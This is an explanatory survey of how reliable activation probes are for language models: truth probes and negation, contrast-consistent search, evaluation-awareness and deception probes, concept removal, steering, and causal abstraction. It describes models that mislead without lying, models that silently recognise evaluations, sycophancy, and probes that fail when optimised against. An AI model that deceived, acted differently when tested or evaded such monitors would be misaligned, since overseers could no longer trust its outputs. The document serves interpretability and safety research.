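In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", from false ones, such as "Alan Turing invented the power loom". Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer language model from Meta, using MLP probes with three hidden layers. They trained the probes on several topics and tested them on another, so a probe could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

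| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | all topics, plus negated statements about companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

About half the negated statements are true, so guessing would score roughly 50%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as the original and be right only about 18% of the time. The probes in the second row scored between these two figures, so "not" changed some of their answers, but too few. Adding negated statements from another topic to the training data raised accuracy only slightly above guessing. These probes had plenty of capacity, so a larger one would probably not have helped.

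Levinstein and Herrmann think that probes trained on labels will always risk finding a property other than truth. Researchers can only label statements whose truth value they are sure of, and nearly all the true ones are also widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say. A probe for any of these properties would score about as well on these statements as a probe for truth. More varied training data can rule out some of the alternatives, but not those that nearly all easily labeled true statements share.

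They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It takes pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise the average of

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. But a probe that gives 1 to every statement without a "not" and 0 to every statement with one also has a loss of zero. Levinstein and Herrmann got roughly this result. On the last layer, their probe's average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55%. This happened even though they had rescaled the two groups of activations separately to hide which statements were negated.

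Stricter consistency rules would not solve the problem. A probe for whether a statement is both true and widely believed can satisfy the same rule as a probe for truth, because the probabilities that the statement does and does not have this property also sum to 1.

### Why negation can reverse a probe's score

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a second feature is responsible. Besides truth, a model may represent how closely the things named in a sentence are associated. Paris and France are just as closely associated in "Paris is not in France" as in "Paris is in France", but only the second sentence is true.

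A small example shows what this does to a probe. Let truth t and association a each be +1 or −1, and let the activation be h = (τt, αa), where τ and α are the strengths of the two features. In plain statements a = t, and in negated ones a = −t. The direction from false statements to true ones is then (τ, α) for plain statements and (τ, −α) for negated ones. The cosine of the angle between these directions is

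cosine = (τ² − α²) / (τ² + α²)

With τ = 1 and α = 2, a probe trained on plain statements computes the score h₁ + 2h₂. A true negated statement has the activation (1, −2) and a score of −3, so the probe labels it false. It mislabels all other negated statements too. If the training data has equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the average true statement is at (1, 0) and the average false one at (−1, 0). The association between h₂ and truth cancels out, so the probe uses only h₁, which encodes truth.

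The cosine is near −1 when association dominates, 0 when the two features are equally strong, and near 1 when truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark observed this sequence in LLaMA-2-13B with statements about cities and their negations. The directions separating true from false statements in the two sets were opposite in early layers, roughly at right angles further on, and aligned in later layers.

As this account predicts, training on statements together with their opposites made probes more accurate on other datasets. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another judged Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann gained much less from adding negations, perhaps because they added only 550 of them to about 16,000 plain statements. Their probes also read the last few layers, while Marks and Tegmark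 chose a layer and token where changing the activation affected the model's answers.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes simply detected plausible text. LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", even though this makes the statement false. For negated statements about cities, truth and probability therefore have a correlation of −0.63. On datasets like this, probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance but the truth probes did well, so the truth probes must have been detecting something other than plausibility. However, Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

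Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception, because a model can mislead without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive in this way.

### Transfer tests from 2026

Testing a probe for evaluation awareness is harder, because nobody can directly observe whether a model has silently recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* creates a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in words. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in less than 1% of responses on every dataset.

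The team then fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen model and used them on the trained model to predict whether the sign would appear later in the response. The table gives AUROC just before the model begins to reason, the point where the probes worked best.

| Dataset | Best probe | Contrast direction TH-16 |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users' conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
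| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The best probe used reasoning in which the original model had mentioned being tested, but even it did no better than chance on the two datasets built to study evaluation awareness. Like the probe of Heidari and colleagues, TH-16 is a difference of averages, taken between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that announce ordinary use. The four directions of this kind had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, and all scored below 0.5 on WildChat. The high scores on BBH mean little, because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

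It isn't clear how much of this failure comes from the probes. The sign appears mostly when a prompt looks like an exam question, and is slightly less likely on prompts where the original model expressed suspicion about the user's intent. So the sign tracks only part of what people mean by evaluation awareness, and a contrast direction might track another part. Further training may also have moved the representation. Leask and Al Moubayed found that a simple transformation of the activation space partly explains some cases where probes from a base model do badly on a fine-tuned version. They write a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's activations, so that rescaling, rotating or shifting the space doesn't affect the probe.

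In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tested probes for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each probe on new data for the behaviour it was trained to detect. The table gives the best AUROC among five probe designs.

| Behaviour | Familiar data | New data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1.000 | AI Liar scenarios | 0.992 |
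| Deception | 1.000 | Roleplaying scenarios | 0.706 |
| High stakes | 0.996 | real conversations | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 0.976 | arithmetic | 0.879 |

The two results for deception suggest that those probes had learned to recognise a context calling for deception, rather than a deceptive answer. In the training data, the assistant begins to state the same fact in both versions of an example, and only the system prompt differs, describing the assistant as honest or deceptive. AI Liar similarly pairs identical answers with different situations, whereas Roleplaying keeps the situation the same and varies whether the answer is honest or deceptive. A probe that recognised the context would therefore do well on AI Liar and badly on Roleplaying, as these probes did.

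The sycophancy probe may also be detecting something simpler, which is agreement with the user. Sycophantic replies agree with a user who is wrong. Of the non-sycophantic training examples, 29% agree with a user who is right, and the other 71% disagree with the user. A probe that detects only agreement would rank a sycophantic reply above the 71% and tie it with the 29%, giving an AUROC of 0.71 + 0.29/2 = 0.855. If the arithmetic set has a similar mix, agreement alone could account for most of the 0.879. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check for this shortcut.

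They attribute their lower scores partly to model size, since earlier studies with 70-billion-parameter models scored around 0.96 on both Roleplaying and the real conversations. For high-stakes probes, size is unlikely to be the main reason. McKenzie and colleagues found that the same probe scored only slightly lower at 8 billion parameters (0.887) than at 70 billion (0.916).

Probes can transfer to new settings, as when the falsehood probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues generalised to sabotage and hidden goals. But a probe that is reliable on ordinary data can become unreliable when training or inputs are optimised against it.

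### Information that the model may not use

A probe can sometimes read a property easily because it was in the input and nothing removed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) tested this with models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They built training sets in which a property such as verb tense was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still read the property from the resulting models. Much of the information came from the models' initial pretrained word vectors. In separate tests on artificial data, probes read properties from the models with accuracy well above chance, even when those properties were random noise.

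To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) call this *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for the property and then delete the component of each activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w

For example, if the probe's direction is w = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is h = (2, 1), then w · h = 2, and deleting the direction gives h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Before adding its constant, the probe's score for h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Another direction may still carry information about the property, so researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. The network then finishes its computation from the altered activations. As a control, researchers delete the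 same number of random directions, because any large change to an activation can damage the network's output.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's word predictions. Removing information about parts of speech hurt the predictions badly, while removing information about phrase boundaries made little difference, although probes could detect those too. Across properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

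Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such methods may leave some of the property in place and delete something else. They prove that even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy, a probe is likely to use other features that correlate with them. In the example of truth and association, a probe trained on plain statements finds the direction (1, 2). Once this direction is deleted, probes can no longer read truth from the plain statements, so the procedure stops. But the direction lies closer to association than to truth, so deleting it removes 80% of the squared length of any change along the association axis and only 20% along the truth axis. If the model's answers then get worse, a researcher might blame the loss of truth, even though the deletion mainly removed association.

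Linear removal can also leave behind information that is encoded nonlinearly. In the earlier example with the activation (a, ab), a logistic-regression probe extracts no information about b, so the removal procedure would stop before deleting anything. A later layer could still recover b by multiplying the two coordinates.

After a researcher removes a property from a representation, the model may behave the same because it has another copy of the information. For example, attention can restore the property from an earlier token that the researcher did not alter. Unchanged behaviour therefore shows only that the model did not need the removed copy.

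### Steering along a probe's direction

Researchers can also add a probe's direction to an activation instead of deleting it. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 models statements about Spanish words and asked whether they were true. They then shifted the activations of false statements along a probe's direction, by enough to turn the average false statement into the average true one in the probe's view. If PD is the probability of answering "TRUE" minus the probability of answering "FALSE", the normalised effect is

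effect = (PD for steered false − PD for false) / (PD for true − PD for false)

If the average PD is 0.8 for true statements, −0.6 for false ones and 0.5 for steered false ones, the effect is 1.1/1.4 = 0.79. An effect of 1 means that steering raises the average PD of false statements to that of true ones. Marks and Tegmark also steered true statements toward false. They compared logistic regression with the difference of means, which is the vector from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. In the table of results for LLaMA-2-13B, each cell gives the effect on false statements, then on true ones.

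| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 |
| Statements about cities and their negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 |

The two methods, trained on the same statements, classified the Spanish examples about equally well, so which direction would change the model's answers could not be predicted from accuracy. The best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that changes only that feature. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature lies along (0.6, 0.8). To read truth without interference, a probe should use (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the unrelated feature. But (0.8, −0.6) equals 1.25 × (1, 0) − 0.75 × (0.6, 0.8), so adding it raises truth and also lowers the unrelated feature. The difference of means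 points along (1, 0) if the unrelated feature is balanced between true and false statements. In their survey, Lee and colleagues likewise separate the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it.

The last row of the table shows the risk of relying on steering alone. The difference-of-means direction for likely text was a poor truth classifier overall, yet it moved the model's answers most of the way. Marks and Tegmark suspect it did so because truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements. A steering test on such data cannot show which of the two properties the direction represents.

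TH-16, the contrast direction that could not detect evaluation awareness, is a more extreme case. Its AUROC on EvalAwareBench was 0.494. But when *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* steered the model along TH-16, the share of responses with the section sign rose from 12% to 56%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0.2%. One possible explanation is that ordinary prompts differ along this direction for many unrelated reasons, which hides the signal from a probe, while strong steering at several layers overrides those differences.

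Steering may also change how a model judges a text without changing how it acts much. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B towards treating low-stakes conversations as high-stakes ones. At the strongest setting, its yes-or-no answers about whether a conversation was high-stakes moved by 1.34 times the normal gap between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. When the model continued the conversations itself, another model's rating of the behaviour rose only from 1.7 to 2.4 on a ten-point scale. For sycophancy on arithmetic, steering along one direction raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4 but shifted the yes-or-no answers the wrong way, and the text became much less coherent. These ratings average only 24 responses each, and nobody compared the rating model's judgements with human ones.

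### Complexity returns in causal tests

Causal tests were supposed to settle what probes could not, but they also need a map from activations to concepts, and the map can be too powerful. This matters most for causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For example, a language model should complete "Ann and Ben had lunch. Ben gave the bill to" with "Ann". One algorithm for this first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, and then outputs the other name. To test whether a network does the same, a researcher proceeds as follows:

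1. Run the network on two sentences, a base and a source, and record an activation from each.
2. Use an invertible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert both activations to new coordinates, some of which stand for the algorithm's intermediate variable (here, which person is the giver).
3. Replace those coordinates in the base with the ones from the source, convert back to an ordinary activation and let the network finish.
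4. Check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. If the giver in the source is the first person named, the network should now complete the base sentence with "Ben".

The researcher trains φ to produce as many matches as possible. It plays the same role as a probe and can be linear or nonlinear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, a network that solves a task passes this test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

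- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough suitably ordered parts to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input, so φ can act as a giant lookup table. For every swap, φ can look up the output the algorithm would give and convert the swapped coordinates to an activation that produces that output. This makes φ the causal counterpart of the unlimited decoder described earlier. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues supports the second assumption for standard language models. The third assumption is less secure because the last step of a language model can make some outputs impossible, although this seems rare in practice.

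Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. With a nonlinear map, the outputs matched the algorithm's after essentially every swap, even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map produced nearly perfect matches throughout training. A linear map's success followed the model's ability much more closely.

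They also trained a small network to judge whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, matches became much rarer at the third layer, as if the network no longer stored the intermediate answers there. With nonlinear maps, this difference between layers disappeared. One of the three algorithms they tried never matched more than about half the time, probably because their map was still too small. So a perfect map may exist without being learnable in practice.

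Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting and note that nothing guarantees it will work on new inputs. When they used different names in training and testing, the nonlinear map failed. A researcher can therefore require a map to work on inputs unlike its training data. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. They point out that philosophers met the same difficulty decades ago. If a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping connects their states, almost any system implements almost any computation, so many philosophers concluded that the definition needed to be stricter. But testing on new inputs doesn't always rule out such maps, since Sutter and colleagues'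 nonlinear maps worked on unseen examples when the names were familiar.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps, to which the theorem does not apply. This is sensible if independent evidence suggests that the network represents the variable linearly, but otherwise the result depends on that untested assumption. Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can combine a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs. They found such "parasite features" in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

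They illustrate the idea with a model that has one coordinate g for the gender of a sentence's subject, which later layers ignore, and another, n, that makes the next verb singular or plural. To put numbers on it, suppose "the man" has the activation (g, n) = (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" has (1, −0.5), and that a negative n leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". A linear map converts these to the coordinates g + n and g − n:

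| | g + n | g − n | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The woman | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | is |
| The man, with g + n from the woman | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | are |

The map turns a difference in the subject's gender into a change in number, so the swap makes the verb plural even though the model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are". Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm under such swaps is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient, even with linear maps.

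Checking the model on unaltered sentences reveals the error in this example. If gender controlled the verb, the model would already follow "the woman" with "are". This check is less useful when two features usually occur together, as truth and plausibility do, because the model's behavior on ordinary sentences then fits both explanations.
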